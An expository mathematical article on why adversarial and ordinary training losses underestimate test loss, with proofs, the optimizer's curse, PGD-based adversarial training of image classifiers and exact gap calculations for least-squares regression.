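# Why adversarial training loss underestimates test loss: the overfitting gap in empirical risk minimisation and adversarial training

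## Training loss, test loss and adversarial loss

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The overfitting gap is the amount by which a fitted model's average loss on new data exceeds its average loss on the data used to fit it. On average, the gap is zero or positive in both ordinary training and adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs altered to make it fail. Engineers use adversarial training to protect image classifiers and similar systems against tampering. The adversarial training loss usually underestimates the finished model's loss when it is attacked on new data.

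### Loss on a sample and loss on new data

A sample consists of n examples, z_1, …, z_n. In classification, each example z is a pair (x, y), where x might be the pixel values of a handwritten digit and y the digit itself. The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single unknown distribution D. Independence is a stricter requirement than it seems. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the case of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. Segments from the same person are not independent, so for a claim about new people, n is 30.

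A model has parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights), and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) puts a penalty on the model's prediction for z. The zero–one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. Neural networks mostly train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. It punishes confident mistakes heavily. Whichever loss one picks, there are two averages to keep apart:

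Training loss: L_n(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z_1) + … + ℓ(θ, z_n)]

Test loss: L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)], where z is a new draw from D

The training loss is also an expectation, but under the empirical distribution D_n, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n examples. D_n varies around D from sample to sample, and the overfitting gap comes from that variation.

Since D is unknown, nobody can compute L(θ) exactly. The "test loss" that practitioners report is an average over a held-out test set, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that treating this estimate as L(θ) can hide test-set noise, data reuse and distribution shift. Below, "test loss" means L(θ) unless the text mentions a test set.

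Because L is unknown, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters θ̂_n that minimise L_n instead. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory of ERM from the late 1960s. Training a deep network follows the same principle, although the algorithm reaches the minimum only approximately and there may be many minimisers.

### Adversarial loss and adversarial training

Now let an adversary change the input slightly before it reaches the model. The adversarial loss, also called robust loss, is the worst that can happen to one example:

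ℓ^ε(θ, z) = the maximum of ℓ(θ, (x + δ, y)) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The label y stays the same. The radius ε limits the size of the perturbation, and the norm ‖·‖ determines how that size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. A common choice for colour images is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The perturbation can always be zero, so the adversarial loss on an example is never below its ordinary, or "clean", loss.

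For a linear classifier the maximum has a closed form. With labels +1 and −1, the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin y(w·x + b). The total reduction is exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is small, but an image has hundreds of pixels and the changes all lower the margin. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) applied this perturbation to a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

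Putting ℓ^ε in place of ℓ in the two averages gives the adversarial training loss L_n^ε(θ) and the adversarial test loss L^ε(θ). Adversarial training (AT) is then ERM with the adversarial loss, a minimum over maxima:

θ̂_n^ε = the θ that minimises (1/n) · [ℓ^ε(θ, z_1) + … + ℓ^ε(θ, z_n)]

Goodfellow and colleagues built on an earlier idea of Szegedy and others by training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the pure min–max form standard.

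In a deep network the inner maximum has no formula. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ adversary runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
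4. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times, and take the loss at the end.

If ε is 8 brightness levels and the step is 2, a pixel already shifted by +7 would move to +9, and the projection returns it to +8. Training alternates between using this attack to perturb a batch of examples against the current θ and adjusting θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. One big step takes less computation than ten small ones, and Goodfellow's group used a single step in the "fast gradient sign method". But *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models trained that way remained vulnerable to iterative attacks.

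The loss PGD finds can never exceed the true maximum, because the maximum is taken over all allowed perturbations, including any that PGD finds. How far it falls short is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They concede that there could still be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that gradient-based methods do not find. A reported adversarial loss may therefore be too low because the attack was weak. This error is separate from the overfitting gap, because it arises on both training data and new data, even for an untrained model.

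### Where the bias comes from

Suppose someone fixes θ before drawing the sample. Each term ℓ(θ, z_i) then has expectation L(θ), and so does their average:

E[L_n(θ)] = L(θ)

For a model fixed in advance, the training loss is an unbiased and fairly precise estimate of the test loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of bounded independent terms strays from its mean. For a sample of 10,000 examples and the zero–one loss, the inequality implies that at most one such sample in twenty would show an error rate more than about 1.2 percentage points below the true one.

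The same holds with an adversary. With θ fixed, the worst perturbation of an example depends only on θ and that example. The adversarial loss is therefore also a function of one example, and E[L_n^ε(θ)] = L^ε(θ). The maximisation does not by itself make adversarial training losses misleading.

The lowest training error among many models tends to underestimate the chosen model's test error, because the same sample is used both to choose the model and to score it. Suppose we build 1,000 classifiers for a yes-or-no question, each by flipping a coin once for every possible input. If there are many possible inputs, each classifier has a test error of practically 50%. On a sample of ten examples, any classifier named beforehand also has an expected training error of 50%, so its training error is an unbiased estimate of its test error. But the chance that at least one of the thousand gets all ten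 right is about 62%, and ERM will pick such a classifier if there is one. If there isn't, the best classifier almost certainly gets nine right. The chosen classifier therefore has a training error of 0% or, almost certainly, 10% otherwise, while its error on new inputs is still about 50%.

Real training searches far more than a thousand candidates, though they resemble one another and some have learned something. The same reasoning still applies, and a short proof establishes the sign of the resulting bias. It also applies to test sets. Once someone uses a test-set score to choose between models, or between saved states of one model during training, the score is part of the selection, and Baygin and colleagues would no longer count it as a test score.

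### The overfitting gap

The overfitting gap is the expected test loss of the fitted model minus its expected training loss. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, define one version for each kind of training:

ERM gap = E[L(θ̂_n) − L_n(θ̂_n)]

AT gap = E[L^ε(θ̂_n^ε) − L_n^ε(θ̂_n^ε)]

The expectation is over training samples, so the difference can be negative in a single run, for instance if the sample contains many unusually hard examples. Both terms must use the same loss function. Subtracting a clean training loss from an adversarial test loss gives a larger number, but part of it is due to the attack, not overfitting.

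Papers on robustness often use accuracy rather than loss. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, reports training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under the same ten-step PGD attack. This is the same idea with the sign reversed, applied to one trained model and with a test set in place of D.

The test loss is the training loss plus the gap, so the gap measures how much the training loss underestimates the test loss. A small gap does not mean that a model is good. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about equally badly on training data and new data.

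### Robust overfitting, the trade-off and excess risk

The terms for the overfitting gap are inconsistent. "Generalisation gap" usually means the same thing, either for a single fitted model or on average. Some authors also use "generalisation error" or "excess risk", but "excess risk" has a different meaning below. The following figures are for an invented image classifier after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training. They use the zero–one loss and are averages over many training samples.

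| Quantity | Larger figure | Smaller figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting gap | Adversarial test loss, epoch 200: 0.50 | Adversarial training loss, epoch 200: 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Robust overfitting | Adversarial test loss, epoch 200: 0.50 | Adversarial test loss, epoch 100, its lowest point: 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Clean–robust trade-off | Clean test loss of this model: 0.15 | Clean test loss of the same architecture after ordinary training: 0.05 | 0.10 |
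| Excess risk | Adversarial test loss, epoch 200: 0.50 | Lowest adversarial test loss that any θ achieves: 0.38 | 0.12 |

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the name "robust overfitting" to a pattern in which adversarial training keeps lowering the training loss while the adversarial test loss stops falling and starts to rise. It is measured by comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, error under attack was 39.0% at its lowest and 45.6% at the end of training. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the effect is severe at large perturbation radii and fairly mild at 2/255.

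The gap can be positive even if the test loss never starts to rise. Suppose the invented model had an adversarial training loss of 0.36 at epoch 100. The gap was then already 0.09, although the test loss had only fallen up to that point. Stopping there would remove the robust overfitting entirely but leave the gap of 0.09. Papers tend to blur the distinction between the gap and robust overfitting. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* treats a smaller gap as a sign of less robust overfitting, although a gap can also shrink because the training loss rose while the test loss stayed the same. Bennouna and colleagues present a theorem about the gap as evidence for robust overfitting, which is a reasonable suggestion but requires a further inference.

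The trade-off is a comparison between two test losses and does not involve the training loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a constructed distribution to show that more data need not help with this. One feature of each input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are each only weakly related to the label, but together they almost determine it. A classifier that combines the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an adversary can reverse all of them with a tiny shift. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution gets at most 19% under attack, whereas one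 that relies only on the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. The argument doesn't involve a training sample, so overfitting can't explain the difference. It is less clear whether natural images force such a choice, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites theoretical work that casts doubt on it.

Excess risk is the test loss of the fitted model above that of the best model in the class. It tells how much better one could have done with the same architecture, and for that question the training loss is only a means. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) splits it into the gap and two other terms:

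excess risk = gap + (training loss reached − lowest possible training loss) + (lowest possible training loss − lowest possible test loss)

Suppose the lowest training loss any θ could reach in the invented example was 0.18. The three terms are then 0.30, 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, and 0.18 − 0.38 = −0.20, which add up to an excess risk of 0.12. Because the last term is negative, a large gap can occur with a modest excess risk. Much of the 0.30 gap arises because the training loss fell well below any loss achievable on new data, and a smaller part arises because the model is worse than it could have been.

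## Showing that the training loss is too low on average

If training finds the lowest possible training loss, that loss is on average no higher than the fitted model's test loss. This has two short proofs, which both hold with or without an adversary. The first compares the fitted model with a model fitted to different data. The second compares both losses with the lowest test loss that any parameters can reach, which also splits the gap between training and test loss into two parts.

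### The two-sample proof

Let g(θ, z) stand for the loss on one example, which can be the ordinary loss ℓ or the adversarial loss ℓ^ε. Draw two independent samples, A and B, of n examples each from D. Write L_A(θ) and L_B(θ) for the average of g over each sample, θ̂_A and θ̂_B for the parameters that minimise those averages, and L(θ) for the expectation of g on a new example. Bennouna and colleagues prove the sign for ERM in three lines:

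(1) E[L(θ̂_A)] = E[L_B(θ̂_A)]

(2) E[L_B(θ̂_A)] ≥ E[L_B(θ̂_B)]

(3) E[L_B(θ̂_B)] = E[L_A(θ̂_A)]

Line (1) holds because θ̂_A is fitted without using B. We can therefore treat θ̂_A as fixed when averaging its loss over B, so this average is an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The same argument fails for A. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that every term of the training loss depends on the whole data set through the fitted model, so the terms are not independent and the law of large numbers does not apply to them.

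Line (2) is the only inequality. By definition, θ̂_B has the lowest average loss on B of all candidate parameters, including θ̂_A. The inequality therefore holds for every pair of samples, so it also holds on average.

The two models have the same expected training loss because A and B come from the same distribution and the same procedure fitted both models, which gives line (3). The chain starts with the expected test loss and ends with the expected training loss, so the gap between them is at least zero. It is exactly zero only if the model fitted to one sample is, with probability 1, also a minimiser on the other.

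In a small example, the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 80% of the time. The only two models are "always yes" and "always no", and ERM picks whichever makes fewer mistakes on three training examples.

| "Yes" answers in the sample | Probability | Fitted model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | always yes | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.384 | always yes | 0.33 | 0.20 |
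| 1 | 0.096 | always no | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.008 | always no | 0 | 0.80 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the training errors average 0.16 and the test errors 0.262, so the gap is 0.102. As an example of line (2), suppose A contains three "yes" answers and B only one. The model fitted to A is wrong on two thirds of B, compared with one third for the model fitted to B.

*Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) gives essentially the same proof and calls the gap "optimism", the usual word in statistics. It also stresses that the set of candidate models must be the same for both samples, a condition that is easy to overlook. The set may grow with n, but it must not depend on the data. Suppose an analyst looks at the training sample, drops the input features that seem useless there, and fits a model to the rest. The models for A and B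 now come from different sets, so θ̂_A may not have been among the candidates for B, and line (2) no longer follows.

### The same proof with an adversary

The three lines work for any g with two properties. For parameters fixed in advance, the average of g over a sample must be an unbiased estimate of its expectation, and the fitted parameters must minimise that average. The adversarial loss has the first property, as the previous section explained, and adversarial training supplies the second. Putting ℓ^ε in place of g gives

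E[L^ε(θ̂_n^ε)] ≥ E[L_n^ε(θ̂_n^ε)]

and the AT gap is therefore at least zero.

The loss need not be convex in θ or in the input, and the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter. Bennouna and colleagues give the three-line proof only for ERM. For the adversarial case, they use a theorem that splits the AT gap into an ERM gap and an adversary shift, and they assume a saddle point, which neural networks need not have. The split may well require that assumption, but it is not needed to establish the sign of the AT gap. The direct proof does not show whether the AT gap is larger than the ERM gap.

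The substitution relies on the radius limiting each example separately. Some methods limit only the average perturbation over the data set. An adversary can then use most of this shared budget on the few examples where it does the most damage, so the loss on one example depends on the others and no function g(θ, z) describes it. The bias still has the same direction, because when a population is divided into samples, an adversary with a separate budget for each sample has fewer options than one with a single budget for the whole population. Even for a fixed θ, the average loss on a sample is therefore at most the population loss, and fitting θ to the sample can only lower it further.

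### Splitting the gap at the best possible model

The second proof uses the parameters θ* that have the lowest test loss of all. Nobody knows them, but they do not depend on the sample. The claim is that

E[L_n(θ̂_n)] ≤ L(θ*) ≤ E[L(θ̂_n)]

The right-hand inequality holds because no fitted model can have a lower test loss than the best one, θ*. For the left-hand inequality, θ̂_n minimises the training loss, so L_n(θ̂_n) ≤ L_n(θ*). Because θ* is fixed, the expectation of L_n(θ*) is L(θ*), and taking expectations of both sides gives E[L_n(θ̂_n)] ≤ L(θ*).

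*Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proves the left-hand inequality in one line by exchanging a minimum and an expectation, since the average of the minima is never above the minimum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) equivalently derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. The expected loss must exist for every candidate, but Mak and colleagues point out that it need not be convex or smooth and that the decisions may be whole numbers. The result therefore also covers a network with weights rounded to a few bits.

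The best test loss divides the gap into two parts:

gap = (L(θ*) − E[L_n(θ̂_n)]) + (E[L(θ̂_n)] − L(θ*))

The first part is how far the training loss falls below the best achievable test loss. The second is the fitted model's expected excess risk, which is how much its test loss exceeds that best value on average. In the yes-or-no example, the best test error is 0.20 and the parts are 0.04 and 0.062. The invented image classifier from the previous section has a training loss of 0.20, a test loss of 0.50 and a best achievable test loss of 0.38, so its parts are 0.18 and 0.12.

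The two parts can be very unequal. When ERM chooses among a thousand coin-flip classifiers, every candidate has a test error of practically 50%, so choosing badly doesn't raise the test error and the whole gap is in the first part.

Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017), in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program*, study convex problems in which the lowest average cost on N examples estimates the lowest true cost with an error of order 1/√N. In favourable cases, such as when the parameters are confined to a Euclidean ball, this error does not depend on the number of parameters. However, the fitted solution's true cost can be far above the optimum. For any number of parameters from three up, they construct a problem in which, when N is no larger than the number of parameters, there is at least a 63% chance that some minimiser on the sample has a true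 cost above the optimum by a fixed amount, which does not shrink as N and the number of parameters grow together. The training loss may therefore be a decent estimate of the best achievable loss but a poor estimate of the fitted model's true loss.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same bias from choosing between investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

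Their simplest case has three options, all with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is the mean of the largest of three such errors, and there is a quick way to calculate it:

1. The difference between two of the errors is normal with variance 2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π, or about 1.128.
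2. The distance from the smallest to the largest of three numbers is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. On average this is 3 × 1.128 / 2 = 1.69.
3. By symmetry, the largest error lies as far above zero on average as the smallest lies below it. Its mean is half of 1.69, or 0.85.

Training selects the predictor with the lowest training loss, so the selected predictor's training loss is too low on average. Suppose three predictors have the same test loss and are each scored on 100 examples. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, its average over 100 examples has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1 and is close to normal. If the errors in the three averages are independent, the lowest average will be about 0.085 below the test loss on average. With a test loss of 0.50, the selected predictor's training loss would therefore average about 0.415. The calculation is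 the same if each of the 100 losses is an adversarial loss.

Assuming independence overstates the bias here, because predictors scored on the same examples tend to have high losses on the same hard ones. A shared error shifts all three averages equally, so it doesn't change which is lowest. If each pair of losses has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 0.042. The bias grows with the number of candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook calculation by Russell and Norvig in which 30 equally good options give a bias of about two standard deviations. That would be 0.2 in the example with 100 scored cases and independent errors.

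The options in these cases are equally good, so the second part of the gap is zero. It becomes positive when the true values differ. Suppose they are 1, 0 and −1, with the same errors as before. The best option then wins 73% of the time, the middle one about 22% and the worst about 5%. On average, the winner's estimate is about 0.22 above the best true value and its own true value is about 0.32 below it, so the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler give this figure in their 2007 correction to their paper. They had originally printed 0.22, which they attributed to an error in their simulation model. One gets 0.22 by subtracting the best option's true value from the winner's estimate, instead of subtracting the winner's own true value. At a separation of 3, the best option wins 98% of the time and the disappointment is 0.07.

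The problem is the naive estimate of what the chosen option is worth, according to Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The curse does not imply that choosing the top option is a mistake. In the case of three equal options, no other choice would have been better, but the estimate was still 0.85 too high.

### The same bias in sample average approximation

Operations researchers call their version of ERM sample average approximation. A haulage company, for example, might want to position its lorries to minimise expected cost under uncertain demand. It draws a sample of demand scenarios and picks the positions with the lowest average cost across them. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, equate the optimizer's curse in this method with the difference between training and testing loss in machine learning.

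Mak and colleagues also prove that the expected minimum of the average loss on the sample never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 examples in turn gives n + 1 subsets of size n. For any model, the average loss over all n + 1 examples is the mean of its average losses on these subsets. The minimum over the full sample is therefore at least the mean of the subset minima, which are the losses ERM would reach on n examples. In the yes-or-no example, the expected training error is 0 with one example, because some model always gets it right, and rises to 0.16 with three and 0.186 with five, approaching 0.20 as the sample grows.

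So the first part of the gap never grows as data accumulate, but it can take a long time to shrink. In the numerical experiments of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), the bias often shrank slowly and could still be significant at large sample sizes. The theorem does not cover the second part of the gap.

Mak and colleagues also use this bias to judge how close a candidate solution is to the best one. Since the minimum on a sample is too low on average, the mean of the minima over many independent samples is a statistical lower bound on the best achievable cost. Evaluating the candidate on fresh scenarios gives an unbiased estimate of its true cost. The difference between this estimate and the lower bound, with allowance for sampling error, limits how much any other solution could improve on the candidate. They tried this on four planning problems, including a motor freight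 carrier and a telecommunications network, with 30 samples for each. Doing the same for a neural network would require 30 training runs that each reach the minimum, which is rarely realistic.

### When the sign holds and when it fails

Both proofs are about averages over samples, so the training error can still exceed the test error on a single sample. In the yes-or-no example, this reversal happens in the 38% of samples that contain two "yes" answers and one "no", where the training error is 0.33 and the test error is 0.20. A larger sample does not prevent reversals. Training will almost always select "always yes", whose training error will be above 0.20 about as often as below, so reversals approach one sample in two while the average difference goes to zero. Liu and colleagues make the complementary point that the probability that the training loss is too low does not vanish as the sample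 grows. Reversals are rare when the gap is large compared with the sampling noise. If a network has an error rate of 20% in training and 50% on new data, luck in drawing the sample could not plausibly close the gap.

**Dependent examples.** The training loss is too low on average even when the examples within a sample are dependent, provided the sample average is unbiased for each fixed decision. Mak and colleagues observe that their inequality needs only this condition. For the 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, the condition holds as long as each segment, taken by itself, has the same distribution as a segment from a new person. Dependence does affect the size of the gap.

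**Regularisation.** Training often minimises L_n(θ) + R(θ), where R is a penalty, for instance on large weights. If R does not depend on the data, line (2) of the two-sample proof becomes

L_B(θ̂_A) + R(θ̂_A) ≥ L_B(θ̂_B) + R(θ̂_B)

The two samples have the same distribution, so R(θ̂_A) and R(θ̂_B) have the same expectation. If that expectation is finite, the penalties cancel, leaving the inequality for the losses alone. The left half of the second proof can fail, because a heavy penalty may keep the training loss above L(θ*). In that case the first part of the gap is negative, and the second part is at least large enough to offset it.

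Luo and Zhu appear to contradict this by reporting that the gap can be negative in ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. But their derivation replaces the sum of squared training residuals with an expression that equals it only when there is no penalty. With a penalty, the expression equals that sum plus the penalty. They therefore subtract a penalised training loss from an unpenalised test loss, and the difference can be negative even if the gap is not.

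If someone tunes the penalty's strength on the training sample, R depends on the data and the cancellation no longer follows.

Having several minimisers is harmless provided that the same rule, which may be random, picks one for each sample. But Luo and Zhu concede that their proof fails if a network does not reach the minimum training loss.

It breaks down gradually, however. Suppose training ends with a loss at most η above the lowest possible training loss. Then L_B(θ̂_A) is at least the minimum on B, which is at least L_B(θ̂_B) − η, and so

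gap ≥ −η

The shortfall only needs to be at most η on average. In the invented classifier, the training loss reached was 0.20 and the lowest possible was 0.18, so the gap is guaranteed to be at least −0.02. The actual gap is 0.30, far above that limit.

For a real network nobody knows the lowest possible training loss, but if the loss can't be negative, η is at most the training loss. A network with an ordinary training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the minimum. We learn nothing new from this, because a test loss that can't be negative is already at most 0.001 below that training loss. In adversarial training the loss often stays well above zero, so the proof alone does not rule out a sizeable negative gap, and we have to measure whether one occurs.

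The argument requires the model to minimise the same loss that is reported. The parameters with the lowest cross-entropy, for example, need not have the lowest error rate. The same problem arises when a model is trained at one radius and evaluated at another, even if training and test loss are both measured at the second radius. The η version still helps in these cases, where η is the amount by which the model's training loss, in the reported measure, exceeds the lowest value any parameters could reach.

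A procedure that ignores the data has a gap of zero on average. One that picks the worst model on the sample has an average gap of zero or less, by the same three-line proof with the inequality reversed. In the yes-or-no example, its average errors would be 0.84 in training and 0.738 on test data. Nobody trains models this way, but the example shows that using the data to choose a model doesn't guarantee a positive gap. The algorithm has to get close to the minimum training loss, or there has to be some other reason for the gap to be positive.

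**A different test distribution.** Lines (1) and (3) require new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose the models in the yes-or-no example are tested on a population where "yes" is right 95% of the time. Their average test error falls to 0.144, below the average training error of 0.16. On a harder population, the average test error would exceed the average training error by more than the overfitting gap. Data augmentation can also make the training loss higher than the test loss, because the training loss is computed on cropped and distorted images and the test loss on clean ones.

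### When the inner attack is weak

The proof for adversarial training uses the true worst-case loss ℓ^ε(θ, z), whereas PGD returns a loss a(θ, z) ≤ ℓ^ε(θ, z). A larger sample won't remove this shortfall, because it does not come from selection.

PGD's shortfall from a perfect attack adds to the overfitting gap. Suppose PGD gives the invented classifier a training loss of 0.20 and a test loss of 0.50, and a perfect attack would give 0.23 and 0.54. The PGD training loss is then 0.34 below the true adversarial test loss. Of this, 0.30 is the gap between the PGD losses and 0.04 is PGD's shortfall on new data. The gap between the true losses is 0.31. Comparing PGD losses on training and test data would not reveal the 0.04, even if it gave a perfect estimate of the gap between them.

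This problem is unlikely to change the sign of the gap. If PGD follows the same fixed procedure on every example, a(θ, z) is itself a loss on one example, where the example can include PGD's random starting point. If training minimises the average of a, the three lines apply with a in place of g, and the computed training loss is on average no higher than the computed test loss. Only the weaker guarantee holds for the true adversarial loss, because parameters that do best against PGD need not do best against the worst perturbation. The gap in the true losses is at least −η, where η must now be at least the amount by which the model's true adversarial training loss exceeds the lowest one possible.

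## Calculating the gap exactly in two simple models

We know from the proof that training loss underestimates test loss on average, but we need specific models to calculate by how much. Two simple models let us do this exactly. In least squares regression, the gap from ordinary training grows with the number of parameters. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, we can also calculate the gap from adversarial training, because the worst perturbation and the fitted weights both have formulas. Depending on the perturbation radius and the sample size, this gap can be many times larger than the one from ordinary training, or smaller.

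### Efron's optimism formula

Suppose each training response is

y_i = f(x_i) + e_i

where x_i lists p features, f(x_i) is the expected response at those features, and e_i is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². A model fitted to n such pairs predicts ŷ_i at x_i, and the loss is the squared error.

It is easiest to start with a test at the training inputs themselves. Keep the inputs, draw a fresh response y_i* at each, and leave the fitted model alone. Expanding both squares gives

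E[(y_i* − ŷ_i)²] − E[(y_i − ŷ_i)²] = 2E[y_i ŷ_i] − 2E[y_i* ŷ_i] = 2 Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

The squared responses cancel because the old and the fresh response have the same distribution, and ŷ_i² occurs in both terms. The second equality holds because the fresh response is independent of the prediction. Averaging over the n examples gives

gap at the training inputs = 2σ²·df/n

df = [Cov(y_1, ŷ_1) + … + Cov(y_n, ŷ_n)] / σ²

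Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, call this Efron's optimism theorem and note that it holds for any fitting procedure. Here df is the model's effective degrees of freedom. It is large when each prediction follows the noise in its own training response.

If the noise is Gaussian and the predictions vary smoothly with the responses, Stein's formula gives df as the expected sum, over the training examples, of the rate at which each prediction changes with its own response. For example, if a method predicts the average response of the k nearest training points, counting the point itself, then raising y_i by 1 raises ŷ_i by 1/k, so df = n/k. With k = 1, the method copies every response and df = n. For the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, df is the expected number of nonzero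 coefficients.

In least squares with p linearly independent features, df is exactly p. The predictions are ŷ = Py, where P projects the n responses onto the p-dimensional space that the features span. The covariance of y_i and ŷ_i is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of P, and because P is a projection, its diagonal entries add up to the dimension of that space, p. The gap at the training inputs is therefore 2σ²p/n.

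Take n = 100, p = 50 and σ² = 1, and suppose that f is linear in the features. The noise has 100 independent directions, each with variance 1. The model fits the noise in 50 of them, which leaves a training error of 50/100 = 0.5. On fresh responses, the error includes new noise in all 100 directions plus the old noise in the 50 directions that the model fitted. The test error is therefore 150/100 = 1.5, and the gap is 1.0, as the formula predicts. These errors don't depend on the true coefficients. Even if the coefficients were all zero and the responses were pure noise, the fitted model would still appear to explain half of the variance.

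### What new inputs add

The overfitting gap concerns new draws from D, which have new inputs as well as new responses. The model does worse on new inputs because some combinations of features hardly vary in the sample. The data determine the fitted coefficients poorly in those directions, and a new input may lie far out in one of them.

For Gaussian features with mean zero this effect has an exact size. Write X for the n × p matrix of training features and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features. The variance of the prediction at a new input x_0 is σ²·x_0ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_0. The expectation of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), provided that p < n − 1. Averaging over x_0 then cancels Σ and leaves σ²p/(n − p − 1), so

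test error at new inputs = σ²·[1 + p/(n − p − 1)]

gap = σ²·[p/n + p/(n − p − 1)]

With 100 examples and 50 features, the test error is 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02, and the gap is 1.52. The best possible test error is 1. The training error is 0.5 below this value and the fitted model's test error is 1.02 above it, which together make up the gap.

| Features p (n = 100, σ² = 1) | Training error | Test error, same inputs | Test error, new inputs | 2σ²p/n | Gap at new inputs |
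|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 | 1.80 | 10.90 |

With ten features the classical formula is nearly right for new inputs too. With 90 it gives about a sixth of the true gap.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that least squares never does better on average at new inputs than at the training inputs, for any feature distribution and even if f is not linear. They split the difference into an excess variance, which is the effect just calculated, and an excess bias, which arises when a linear model cannot match f. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, the Gaussian formula predicted the excess variance very accurately for Gaussian and evenly spread features, but the true value was considerably higher for features with long tails. When they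 made f nonlinear, the excess bias was larger than the bias at the training inputs. Efron's formula does not account for this excess bias.

### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Many modern models have more parameters than examples and can interpolate, that is, reproduce every training response exactly. When they do, ŷ_i = y_i, each covariance is σ², and df = n. Efron's formula then gives a gap of 2σ² at the training inputs. This is correct because the training error is zero and the difference between two independent responses at the same input has variance 2σ². But the formula gives the same gap for every interpolating model, however well or badly the model predicts at other inputs.

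Two models both return y_i at each training input. At all other inputs, the first returns the true mean f(x) and the second returns f(x) + 2σ. If the features are continuous, a new input practically never coincides with a training input, so the first model has a test error of σ², the lowest possible, and the second has σ² + 4σ² = 5σ². Both have zero training error, so their gaps are also σ² and 5σ², even though both have n degrees of freedom.

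Patil and colleagues replace the classical measure with one based on new inputs. They take least squares on Gaussian data with a truly linear f as a yardstick, and ask how many features d it would need to have the same gap as the model in question:

gap of the model = σ²·[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

The solution d is the model's random-X degrees of freedom. It can be fractional and ranges from 0 to n − 1, because the least-squares gap grows without limit as d approaches n − 1. With n = 100, the first of the two imaginary models has about 38 degrees of freedom and the second about 80. For least squares on such data, d equals p, as before.

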